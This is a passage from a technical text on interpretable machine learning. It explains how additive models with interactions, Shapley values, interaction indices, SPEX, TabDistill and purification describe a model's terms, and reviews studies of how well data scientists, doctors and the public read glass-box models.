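A list of a model's largest terms can be exact and still leave out most of the calculation. Caruana and colleagues trained a second GA2M, with 4,456 terms, to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted chance of 93%, the six largest terms were all for drugs, mostly for cancer and its treatment, which a doctor could recognise as a sign of aggressive chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, but going from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9. More than two thirds of that increase came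 from smaller terms.

### What Shapley values add together

Anyone who can run a black box can change its inputs and watch the predictions. The 1990s researchers could have switched the asthma input on and off for every patient and averaged the difference in predictions, then done the same for the other features. Joint effects are harder to check because 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples.

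Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players, are a popular way to explain single predictions. The value for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out j, |S| is the size of the group, d is the total number of features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The result is the average change in the prediction when j is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features one at a time. These averages, summed over all features, equal the difference between the patient's prediction and the prediction with nothing known.

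The difficulty is that interactions disappear into the scores of single features. Compare a model that adds 5 points only for patients who are both over 60 and have high blood pressure with one that adds 2.5 for each:

| Known features | Joint rule | Two separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Age over 60 | 0 | 2.5 |
| High blood pressure | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

For a patient with both, each feature has a Shapley value of 2.5 in either model, but lowering the patient's blood pressure would remove 5 points under the joint rule and only 2.5 under the other rule. In general, a feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of each of its interactions, which is half of a pairwise interaction and a third of a three-way one.

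An analyst must also choose how to fill in unknown features. Software commonly uses values from other rows. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) warns that when features depend on one another, this produces unrealistic cases in regions where the model had little or no training data. Using only values that fit the known features avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

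Shapley values also describe only the model, and a feature it relies on may have no real relationship to the outcome. Molnar and colleagues trained XGBoost on 20 features of pure noise. The Shapley values correctly showed that the model relied on several of them, although none helped it predict new cases.

The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical for most models. Tree ensembles are an exception, because the Tree SHAP method uses their structure to compute the values quickly.

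### Friedman's H statistic

Averages can hide an interaction. In one of Molnar and colleagues' simulations, the outcome falls by 6 for each unit of x₂ when x₃ is negative, and rises by 6 when x₃ is zero or more. Both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The partial dependence curve for x₂, computed by setting x₂ to each value in every row and averaging the predictions, is nearly flat, so a reader would conclude that x₂ hardly matters.

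Friedman's H statistic makes use of such averages to measure interactions. It compares the average prediction for two features set together, PD₁₂, with the sum of their separate curves, PD₁ and PD₂, after centring all three on zero:

H² = Σ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σ PD₁₂²

The sums run over the rows of the data. H² is 0 if the two features do not interact and 1 if their joint effect consists entirely of interaction. In the simulation, the formula that generated the data has an H² of 1 for x₂ and x₃.

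Because H² is a ratio, an interaction a thousand times weaker would also score 1 if neither feature had an effect of its own. Like the curves it is computed from, H² depends on artificial rows that may be unrealistic. It also requires many predictions, about a million for the joint average of one pair with 1,000 rows. It misses interactions that reverse depending on the value of a third feature, as in parity.

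### Reading interactions from a network's weights

Neural interaction detection avoids these repeated predictions. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method described in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* takes the smallest absolute weight among the features in a candidate group and multiplies it by the unit's influence on the output, which it estimates from the absolute weights on all later paths. It then adds up the results over all units.

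Suppose a unit has weights of 2.0 on age, 0.5 on blood pressure and 0.1 on smoking, and an influence of 3. The unit contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the pair of age and blood pressure, and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the group of three. The method uses the smallest weight because a group can't interact at a unit where one of its members has zero weight. For higher-order interactions, it considers only the features with the two largest weights at each unit, then the three largest, and so on, instead of searching every possible group.

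On ten artificial functions of ten features, the method's scores ranked interacting pairs above non-interacting ones with an average AUC of 0.92. The H statistic scored 0.76, though its results also depended on how well its underlying rule-based model fit the data. Additive Groves, a much slower method by Sorokina and colleagues, scored 0.87.

The method assumes that large first-layer weights indicate interactions and that later layers don't cancel them. Later layers can cancel them, because two nonlinear units can combine into a linear function, as in max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. The method also reports linked pairwise interactions, such as those in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, as one three-way interaction.

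An ordinary network may model main effects with units that combine several features, which makes those effects look like interactions. Giving each feature its own small network for its main effect helped with two of the ten functions, but on another it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70, because three separate curves could approximate a real three-way interaction.

### Indices that disagree about the same model

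Interaction indices extend Shapley values from single features to groups. For a pair, they compute the four-cell contrast, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), for every possible set of other known features and take a weighted average. The Banzhaf interaction index weights all these sets equally. The Shapley interaction index gives each set size the same total weight, divided equally among the sets of that size.

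The choice of weights can change a pair's interaction score. Suppose a model outputs 1 when four features are all present and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the contrast is 1 if both other features are present and 0 in the remaining three cases. The Banzhaf index averages these four cases equally, so it is 1/4. The Shapley index is 1/3 because it gives a third of the weight to each possible number of other features present (zero, one or two). The Shapley–Taylor index, when limited to pairs, divides the output equally among all six pairs, so each gets 1/6. All three numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the model contains a four-way interaction.

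The sign can also mislead. *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery* (Tsang, 2020) includes a sentiment analysis example with the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose "bad" alone lowers a review's score by 0.6, "awful" alone by 0.7, and both together by 0.9. The contrast is −0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = +0.4. Tsang objects that the Shapley–Taylor index gives the pair a positive score when its contribution should be negative. The positive number is correct as a measure of interaction, since the second word lowers the score less than it would alone. It misleads only if a reader takes it as the sentiment of the two words together.

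The computation these indices require also grows quickly with the number of features. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), one general framework for computing them can handle only up to about 20 features, while many modern problems have hundreds.

### SPEX and the search for a few large terms

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. One of its examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where the positive meaning comes from the combination of "never" and "fails". Methods that score single words give each of the two a separate positive score, while SPEX identifies the pair.

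SPEX hides different sets of words and records the model's output each time. A Fourier transform can write these outputs exactly as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group of words. Each coefficient is multiplied by +1 if an even number of the group's words are visible, and by −1 if an odd number are. A six-word input has 64 coefficients, but a 1,000-word input has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. SPEX assumes that nearly all of these are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small groups, usually of fewer than five words.

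The search for the large coefficients has three steps:

1. SPEX runs the model on a structured batch of masks, which mixes all the coefficients into 256 sums. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the batch with certain words switched between hidden and visible. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group, much as binary digits identify a number.
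3. An error-correcting code, like those that protect messages on noisy lines, determines which words to switch. SPEX can then identify the group even if noise gives some of the signs wrongly.

With the published settings, 1,000 inputs require roughly 38,000 runs of the model. By comparison, 1,000 inputs form about 8 trillion groups of five.

The result is a short formula that approximates how the model's output changes when words in one text are hidden. Kang and colleagues measured its R² on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, it reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that score single words.

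The formula will be incomplete if a prediction depends on many small interactions or on one large group. Because a random mask hides about half of the words, even a high R² mostly reflects how well the formula predicts the model's response to heavily masked sentences, not to slight changes in the original.

### Handing a foundation model's interactions to an EBM

If the most accurate models for tabular data are now black boxes, their interactions might be worth copying. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TabDistill. The method gives a table to TabPFN-2, an earlier version of the foundation model TabPFN, and applies SPEX to the prediction for each row to look for interactions of up to three features. It converts SPEX's coefficients into a version of the Banzhaf index,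 then counts how often each interaction appears across the rows. The most frequent interactions go to an EBM, which learns their shapes from the data.

Jia and colleagues tested this method on 35 datasets with numerical outcomes and 44 with categorical outcomes, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. They compared it with FAST, the usual way to choose pairs for an EBM, and with RuleFit, which takes interactions from the rules in a random forest. Every final model was an EBM with one to eight interactions. The table gives average ranks among nine methods, where lower is better. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors.

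| Measure | Interactions | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| Mean absolute error | 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 |
| Mean absolute error | 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Mean absolute error | All settings | 3.52 | 4.64 | 5.16 |
| F1 score | All settings | 3.05 | 3.81 | 4.31 |
| AUC | 1 | 2.80 | 4.05 | 4.91 |
| AUC | 6 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 4.16 |

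TabDistill's advantage was largest when the EBM could have only one interaction, which is when the choice of interaction matters most. FAST had a higher AUC than TabDistill with five or six interactions.

The ranks probably exaggerate the differences. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill with different indices, and they often performed similarly, so a small change in FAST's performance can move it from first to eighth or ninth. FAST also proposes only pairs, so part of TabDistill's lead may come from allowing triples rather than from choosing better pairs.

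The interactions TabDistill selected were fairly stable. With 300 samples instead of 500, it kept 88% of its eight interactions on average, while FAST kept 59%. TabDistill also worked with TabICL, another tabular foundation model.

Jia and colleagues also ranked six kinds of model by mean absolute error on numerical datasets from one of their three collections. TabPFN had the best average rank at 1.63, followed by the EBM with four TabDistill interactions at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. Linear regression, a spline GAM and a decision tree all averaged between 4.3 and 4.8. On these small tables, a glass box with four interactions usually beat boosted trees but not the foundation model. The ranking doesn't include an EBM with pairs from FAST, so we can't tell from it how much of the EBM's lead over XGBoost is due to TabDistill.

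One dataset lists 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars with seven features, including age, mileage and the seller's location. With ten interactions from each method, the EBM's mean absolute error was 536 with TabDistill, 540 with FAST and 546 with RuleFit, so TabDistill improved on FAST by less than 1%.

TabDistill also found a three-way interaction between longitude, latitude and model type. In the south, the median price was $3,500 higher for non-sport cars than for sport cars in both the east and the west. In the north, the difference was about $3,700 in the west and $4,300 in the east. These medians don't account for the cars' age or mileage, so they support the interaction only weakly. Half of TabDistill's ten interactions involved three or more features, which makes the EBM harder to plot than one with only pairs.

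### Candidates for a new model, or a summary of the old one

In TabDistill, errors in the explanation of TabPFN do limited harm. The EBM refits every proposed interaction to the data, and testing on held-out rows shows whether it improves predictions. The finished model's prediction is the exact sum of its terms, wherever the list of interactions came from. However, Jia and colleagues warn that false or unstable interactions can carry over from the foundation model, and that the search often takes a lot of computation on large datasets.

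The same list would be a poor explanation of TabPFN itself, because it records only the interactions SPEX found most often, not everything that went into a particular prediction. A doctor who wanted to know why TabPFN rated one patient as high-risk could get an approximate formula from SPEX, but deleting a term from that formula would not change TabPFN.

Bruninx and colleagues built an EBM, with terms chosen by experts, to imitate a neural network that controls a wind farm. The network reduced the cost of the farm's forecasting errors by 93%, the EBM by 82%, and a simple price rule of the kind common in the industry by 54%. Because the EBM matched the network's decisions only roughly, its terms would often be wrong as explanations of what the network did. If the wind farm runs the EBM instead, the same terms are the actual reasons for its decisions, but the cost reduction is 11 percentage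 points smaller.

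## Why equally good predictions allow different terms

A GA2M's prediction is the exact sum of its terms, but other terms can add up to the same prediction. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give a short example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The two sides are equal for all values of x₁ and x₂. The main effect of x₁ rises on the left but falls on the right, where the pairwise term makes up the difference. If x₁ were the dose of a drug, two analysts could plot opposite dose curves from the same model.

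Centring a linear model relies on the same freedom, but a GA2M has much more of it, because a pairwise term can hold any function of its two features, including a function of just one. An analyst can add any function of age to the age curve and subtract it from the heat map for age and blood pressure without changing any prediction or the heat map's four-cell contrast. But the curve and the heat map's colours, which are what readers look at, can change completely.

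### Purification, step by step

Purification removes this freedom by moving into the main effects every part of a pairwise term that can be written as a sum of single-feature effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) bases the method on the functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a constant, main effects, pairwise terms and so on. Every row and column of a pairwise term's heat map must average zero, and so must every main effect's curve, with the averages weighted by how common each combination of values is.

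Take the function 4x₁x₂ with two binary features and four equally common combinations. Suppose the model holds all of it in the heat map. The algorithm moves the row averages into the effect of x₁, then the column averages into the effect of x₂, and finally the averages of the two main effects into the constant:

| Step | Heat map at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Effect of x₁ at 0 and 1 | Effect of x₂ at 0 and 1 | Constant |
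|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Move row averages | 0, 0, −2, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Move column averages | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| Move main-effect averages | 1, −1, −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 |

Every line of the table gives the same four predictions. In the last line, each main effect and the interaction take the values −1 and 1 equally often, so each has a variance of 1. The predictions have a variance of 3, so the interaction accounts for only a third of the variance, even though the predictions can be written as a single product.

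Purification also shows that some seemingly different interactions are nearly the same. For example, one alarm might sound only when two switches are both on, and another when at least one is on. After purification, their main effects are identical and their interactions differ only in sign.

This can change the conclusions of research. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a 2016 study that had tested whether random forests can learn interactions between genetic variants, and whose results seemed discouraging. One of its artificial datasets, labelled "interaction only", used just the product of two variants. After purification, that product also has main effects, a third as large as those in the dataset labelled "synergistic", while the interactions in the two datasets are equally strong. Lengerich and colleagues therefore interpreted the results as showing that the forests could learn interactions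 but favoured those between variants with strong main effects.

A GA2M made of XGBoost trees of depth two was trained on the California housing data. Before purification, its heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This result came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared once the purification algorithm moved the separate effects of latitude and longitude out of the heat map.

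EBMs need less purification because they fit the main effects before the pairs. *dnamite* (2025), a paper on a software package for neural additive models, lists fitting all the terms together and then purifying them as one of the two usual approaches. But fitting main effects first isn't always enough. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification left the curve for age almost unchanged but clearly altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many of the pairs. Some curves also became more jagged. Purification doesn't change the predictions, so the roughness must already have been in the heat maps, where it was harder to see.

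### The same function in another population

The averages depend on how common each combination of feature values is, so the purified terms do too. Suppose the function is still 4x₁x₂, but the two features usually match, with probability 0.4 for each of (0,0) and (1,1) and 0.1 for each of (0,1) and (1,0). With these weights, subtracting the column averages makes the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm has to repeat the passes until all the averages are close to zero.

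| | Four equally common cells | Features usually match |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.6 |
| Each main effect at 0 and 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Interaction where the features match | 1 | 0.4 |
| Interaction where they differ | −1 | −1.6 |
| Variance of the interaction | 1 | 0.64 |
| Variance of the predictions | 3 | 3.84 |

The interaction's share falls from a third to a sixth, although the function hasn't changed. The two main effects together account for the other 3.2 units of variance. Each has a variance of 1, and the remaining 1.2 arises because they tend to rise and fall together, so it can't be attributed to either feature alone.

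Suppose two hospitals used this function to score their patients, and the columns of the table described their patient populations. Comparing the purified terms would make the interaction seem more important at the first hospital. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) is about errors of this kind.

Researchers also disagree about which weights to use. Lengerich and colleagues consider it correct to weight by the true distribution of the data, but analysts have to estimate that distribution from a limited sample. In a model of COMPAS risk scores, the strength of the main effects varied considerably across the three estimates Lengerich's team tried. Park and colleagues, and the later *SCAN* (2026), instead weight each feature by its own distribution, as if the features were independent. In the example, each feature is 1 half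 of the time in both populations, so their rule would give the first column's terms in both cases. This rule keeps the terms the same when only the correlation changes, but it gives full weight to combinations that hardly occur. Langbein and colleagues note that each reference distribution gives a different decomposition, with its own interpretation.

Even with agreed weights, the decomposition can fail to be unique. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, the function could be written using x₁ alone, x₂ alone, or any mixture of the two. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a unique and stable decomposition for continuous features, assuming that the probability density stays above some positive minimum everywhere in a box-shaped region. Real tables often break this condition because some combinations of values don't occur, such as a toddler who weighs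 100 kilograms in a table of patients.

Park and colleagues build the zero-average rule into the network, so no purification is needed afterwards. They compared their model with two other neural additive models on nine datasets and scored how much the terms varied between training runs, where lower is better. With pairs included, the average scores were about 0.042 for their model, 0.069 for neural basis models and 0.079 for NAMs. On three artificial functions, they also used the size of each term to identify which terms were present. Their model did this with an AUC of at least 0.94, while the NAMs scored below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. The rule helps a great deal, but the terms can still change when the model is trained on another sample.

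### Product coefficients in logit models

Purification works on the scale on which a model adds its terms. If a model adds them in log-odds but readers care about probabilities, another step is needed to find the interactions in the probability. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, warn that the coefficient of a product term in such a model does not measure the interaction in the probability and can have the opposite sign.

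Suppose each of two risk factors adds 2 to the log-odds, and their product adds another 0.5. Two people differ in some other feature, which gives them different starting points:

| Risk | Person starting at −4 | Person starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1.8% | 50.0% |
| Either factor alone | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Both factors | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Interaction in percentage points | +40.2 | −27.3 |

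The coefficient is 0.5 for both people. The factors reinforce each other in probability for the first person, but for the second, one factor already raises the risk to nearly 100%, so the other can add little.

This mistake was once widespread. According to Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, 72 articles in 13 economics journals used interaction terms in nonlinear models between 1980 and 2000, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly. The coefficient can be interpreted in terms of odds, since raising e to its power gives the factor by which the odds ratio for one feature changes when the other is present. Norton and colleagues add that even this factor is often misread as an odds ratio, when it is a ratio of two odds ratios.

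They fix this by computing the four-cell contrast in probabilities for each person, or the mixed derivative for continuous features, along with its standard error. A significance test on the coefficient can't replace this, because the interaction in probability may be large even when the coefficient is zero. The result is a distribution of interactions, often both positive and negative, so an analyst who wants a single number still has to decide which people to average over. Some economists try to avoid the problem by fitting a straight line to the probability itself, but according to a post on the blog Data Colada, this only hides it.

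### Curves for three or more classes

With more than two possible outcomes, even a single-feature curve can point the wrong way. A GAM for several classes has one curve per feature for each class. It adds up a score F for every class and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(Fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ)

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, prove that adding the same function to every class's curve for a feature leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same amount. They show six models of one feature and three classes that make identical predictions, even though the curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third.

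Suppose a feature goes from 0 to 1, and the three classes are equally likely at 0:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the fitted curve | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| After subtracting 4 from each | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| After subtracting the average, 1.33 | +1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| Probability, from 33% to | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The fitted curve for class B rises while the probability of class B falls by two thirds. In the third row, each curve moves in the same direction as its probability.

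The repair by Zhang and colleagues finds such a shift automatically. At each value of a feature, it looks for a shift that makes every class's curve rise or fall with that class's average predicted probability. Among these shifts, it chooses the one that makes the curves smoothest. They proved that a suitable shift always exists.

They applied the method to nearly four million US births in 2011, with 12 classes: survival, ten specific causes of death, and all other causes. The usual display measures each cause of death relative to survival. There, the curves for all 11 death classes fell as birthweight rose to 3 kilograms, and a medical expert asked why the risks did not differ more by cause. The shift made the differences visible. The risk of death from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms, and the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in an accident than larger ones.

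The repaired curves follow average probabilities, so an individual's probability can still move in the opposite direction. In 2019, the method did not yet cover pairwise terms.

### Features that can stand in for one another

In all the cases so far, the model's function stays fixed and only its description changes. With concurvity, where one of a model's shape functions is nearly a combination of others, training can arrive at different functions that fit the data equally well.

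The simplest case is a table in which two columns, x₁ and x₂, are identical. If the outcome equals x₁, a model can use x₁ alone or 5x₁ − 4x₂, and the predictions will be the same for every row. The second model's two steep curves cancel, but a reader would think both features mattered greatly. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the two models would predict 1 and 5. The table has no such row, so it can't be used to tell which prediction is right.

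A check for correlated columns doesn't always reveal the problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feature z that follows a bell curve around zero and a second feature, its absolute value |z|. Their correlation is zero, yet a flexible curve can turn z into an exact copy of |z|.

They add a penalty to the training of neural GAMs:

error + λ × average of |corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

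The penalty applies to the correlation between two features' contributions, not between the features themselves. When the penalty term equals zero, no contribution can be a combination of the others. For the two identical columns, a NAM trained without the penalty used both, while one trained with it used mainly one, and the random starting weights determined which. When the columns had a correlation of 0.9, the penalized model usually relied on the true predictor.

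Siems and colleagues then trained NAMs on the California housing data from 60 random starts, with and without the penalty. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other. The penalty made both contributions small and also made each feature's importance vary less between runs. But for pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importance values fell into two clusters, because some runs relied on one feature and some on the other.

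The penalty raised the RMSE by about 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues call this loss of accuracy insignificant, but it is larger than the typical gap between EBMs and XGBoost on TabArena. They left pairwise terms to future work.

In the same situation, an EBM splits the credit between similar features. Whether a model splits the credit or gives it all to one feature, a reader can't tell which of them matters. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show this in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* with seven artificial features, of which only the first, fifth and sixth directly affect the outcome. The third feature helps to generate the fifth. A NAM with the three true features had an RMSE of 0.528, and one with the third feature in place of the fifth had an RMSE of 0.539. The results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so accuracy does little to identify the model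 with the true features.

In another test, the penalty removed the correlation between two contributions but left a nonlinear dependence between them, so each feature's separate effect was still unclear. Zhang, Martinelli and John suggest giving experts several good models instead of one. The experts can then see which curves all the models share, but they need knowledge from outside the data to choose among the rest.

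### Equally accurate algorithms with contradictory curves

Different GAM algorithms can produce models that predict about equally well on the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared GAM algorithms on ten classification datasets. Average AUCs were between 0.864 and 0.866 for EBMs, boosted one-split trees from XGBoost, splines, and FLAM, which penalizes jumps in its curves.

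The models' curves often disagreed. On a dataset recording whether 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended, a spline model showed a strong effect of race on predicted risk. A variant of the EBM that always improves the most useful feature next, instead of rotating through all of them, showed almost none, although the two models had nearly equal AUCs (0.743 for the spline model and 0.745 for the EBM variant). Predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model but not at all in the FLAM model.

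The curve for race is flat, but the predictions could still be racially biased, because other features that correlate with race may carry the same information. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend models that spread their effects over many features for finding bias, since bias can be hidden in a sparse model.

Sparse models may also predict worse for small groups, which have little influence on the overall error. In the Broward County data, the sparse EBM's log-loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. These differences may be due to chance, since there were only 31 Asian defendants and the sparse model did better for the 11 Native American defendants.

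The evidence from a census dataset of 32,561 people is somewhat stronger. Removing race from an ordinary EBM raised the log-loss by only 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. With the sparse variant, the loss rose by 19% in the smallest group and by 5% overall. The sparse model was therefore worse on that measure, even though its AUC was only 0.002 lower.

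Other disagreements arose because the algorithms can fit different shapes. In data from intensive care patients, the software had filled in missing values of one oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk drops sharply at exactly 332. EBMs and FLAM showed the drop, but the spline spread it over the range from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients there.

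The EBM also showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. In another experiment, they kept the patients' features but generated new outcomes from a smooth spline model, so the true curve had no jumps. The tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so some of the pattern may come from the algorithm rather than from treatment.

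In general, each algorithm was best at recovering curves generated by an algorithm of its own kind. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues scored each algorithm by its worst result across five kinds of generator, on a scale where 100 is the best of the methods tested. FLAM averaged 54, one-split XGBoost 52, EBMs 38 and splines 35. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, though one of them, Caruana, also helped develop the EBM. Comparing several algorithms reveals which curves change with the algorithm, but it can't show that a curve is real, since algorithms with the same bias can produce the same artefact.

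### Why a correct term need not describe a cause

If all the algorithms agree, the terms are pure, and the features don't overlap, a term correctly describes how the predicted outcome varies with a feature among people like those in the data. But like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, it may fail to describe what would happen if someone changed the feature.

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) discusses predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. In its data, sex is related to misuse through social and behavioural factors, and a network can partly infer sex from the scan. The network may therefore assign a higher risk to any brain that looks male, even if the scan shows no sign of a disorder.

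Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of men and 10% of women misuse alcohol, regardless of their brains. A brain measurement is large in 80% of men and 20% of women, and the data contain equal numbers of men and women. Among people with a large measurement, 80% are men, so the misuse rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. Among the others, it is 12%. A model with the measurement as its only feature correctly predicts a difference of six percentage points, even though the measurement has no effect on misuse.

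Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a general version of this for additive models. If a model leaves out a feature Z that has its own effect, its estimate for X is

true effect of X + average effect of Z among cases with that value of X

In the example, the first part is zero and the second produces the six points. Adding sex to the model as a separate term corrects the estimate, because within each sex the misuse rate is the same for both sizes.

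A popular alternative is to make the predictions uncorrelated with sex, for instance by subtracting each sex's average prediction, which is 16.8% for men and 13.2% for women. After the subtraction, men score +1.2 with a large measurement and −4.8 with a small one, while women score +4.8 and −1.2. Both sexes now average zero, but the false six-point difference between large and small measurements remains. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that such corrections don't, in general, remove the bias. They also object to the concurvity penalty, because forcing two contributions to be uncorrelated changes what each one means. If sex really altered the brain in a way that led to misuse, the correlation would be part of the scan's true effect.

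Adding the missing feature brings back the problem of concurvity, because a flexible network can reproduce the effect of sex in the training data and leave the sex term with an arbitrary value. In simulations, training the network and the sex term together eventually gave the right answer but needed more data. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead train the network first, then refit only its last layer together with the added features, using different rows of data for each step. On real brain scans in which they had deliberately created a false association, this brought accuracy close to that of a model trained without the association.

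The method assumes that the effects are additive and that the data record every confounder (an outside factor that influences both the feature and the outcome). If the table in the example had no column for sex, we could not tell from it where the six points came from. Heat maps, like crossed terms, can pick up the effect of an omitted product.

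## How much of a glass-box model people can read

A reader who can see a term may still not understand it, even if the term is stable and correct. Researchers have tested this on members of the public, data scientists and doctors, with mixed results.

### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its prediction alone or its coefficients as well, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The predictions were the same in all four groups for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers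 presented the model.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model, even though copying the model would have improved their estimates on average.

Both models overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because they lack an interaction between the two features and add the same amount for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there are. Most surprisingly, people who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. This happened again in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, but not in a third, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

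Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the participants about it. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients once again corrected the model less than those who didn't. The difference essentially disappeared among participants who were warned.

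These models had at most eight features and no interactions, so they were far simpler than a typical EBM. Even so, in the first two experiments, participants who saw the clear eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions and estimating prices. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

However, the researchers had chosen the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the coefficients that the model would overprice it. The clear model helped people who studied it in advance to find a fault, even though it hindered people using it to judge one apartment after another.

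### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Professionals can also miss faults that are visible in a plot, as Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They gave 11 data scientists a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a high income, and built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This made the predictions spike at age 38.

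Six of the data scientists used plots of a GAM from InterpretML, and the other five used plots of Shapley values for a LightGBM model. Only four of the 11 noticed something wrong with the spike, and the participants recognised an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One of them said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

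Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw the GAM plots read them more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort than those who saw the Shapley plots. One likely reason is that LightGBM's interactions give people of the same age different Shapley values for age, so the plot shows a cloud of points instead of a curve. This is good evidence for glass boxes, although some of the researchers, including Nori and Caruana, had also worked on InterpretML.

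However, few participants knew what the plots measured. Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis represented in the plots of single features. Across both tools, 1.9% of answers were accurate, 7.5% were partly accurate, and 48% showed no understanding. Some participants thought the score was the model's prediction, so they could not have added up contributions in log-odds as in the pneumonia example.

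About half of the participants saw plots with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features look the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users were more sceptical than users of Shapley values. Still, few people in any group said they suspected a problem. About two thirds of all participants rated the model highly on readiness for deployment, and people with more machine learning experience tended to give lower ratings.

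### Doctors and heat maps

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested how well 12 doctors at a German university hospital could read a glass-box model. The model was a GA2M with 34 curves and 34 heat maps, which they had trained to predict deaths in intensive care. After a ten-minute video, each doctor studied four of each and judged 30 statements about them, such as that risk rises when a patient takes more than 15 breaths per minute.

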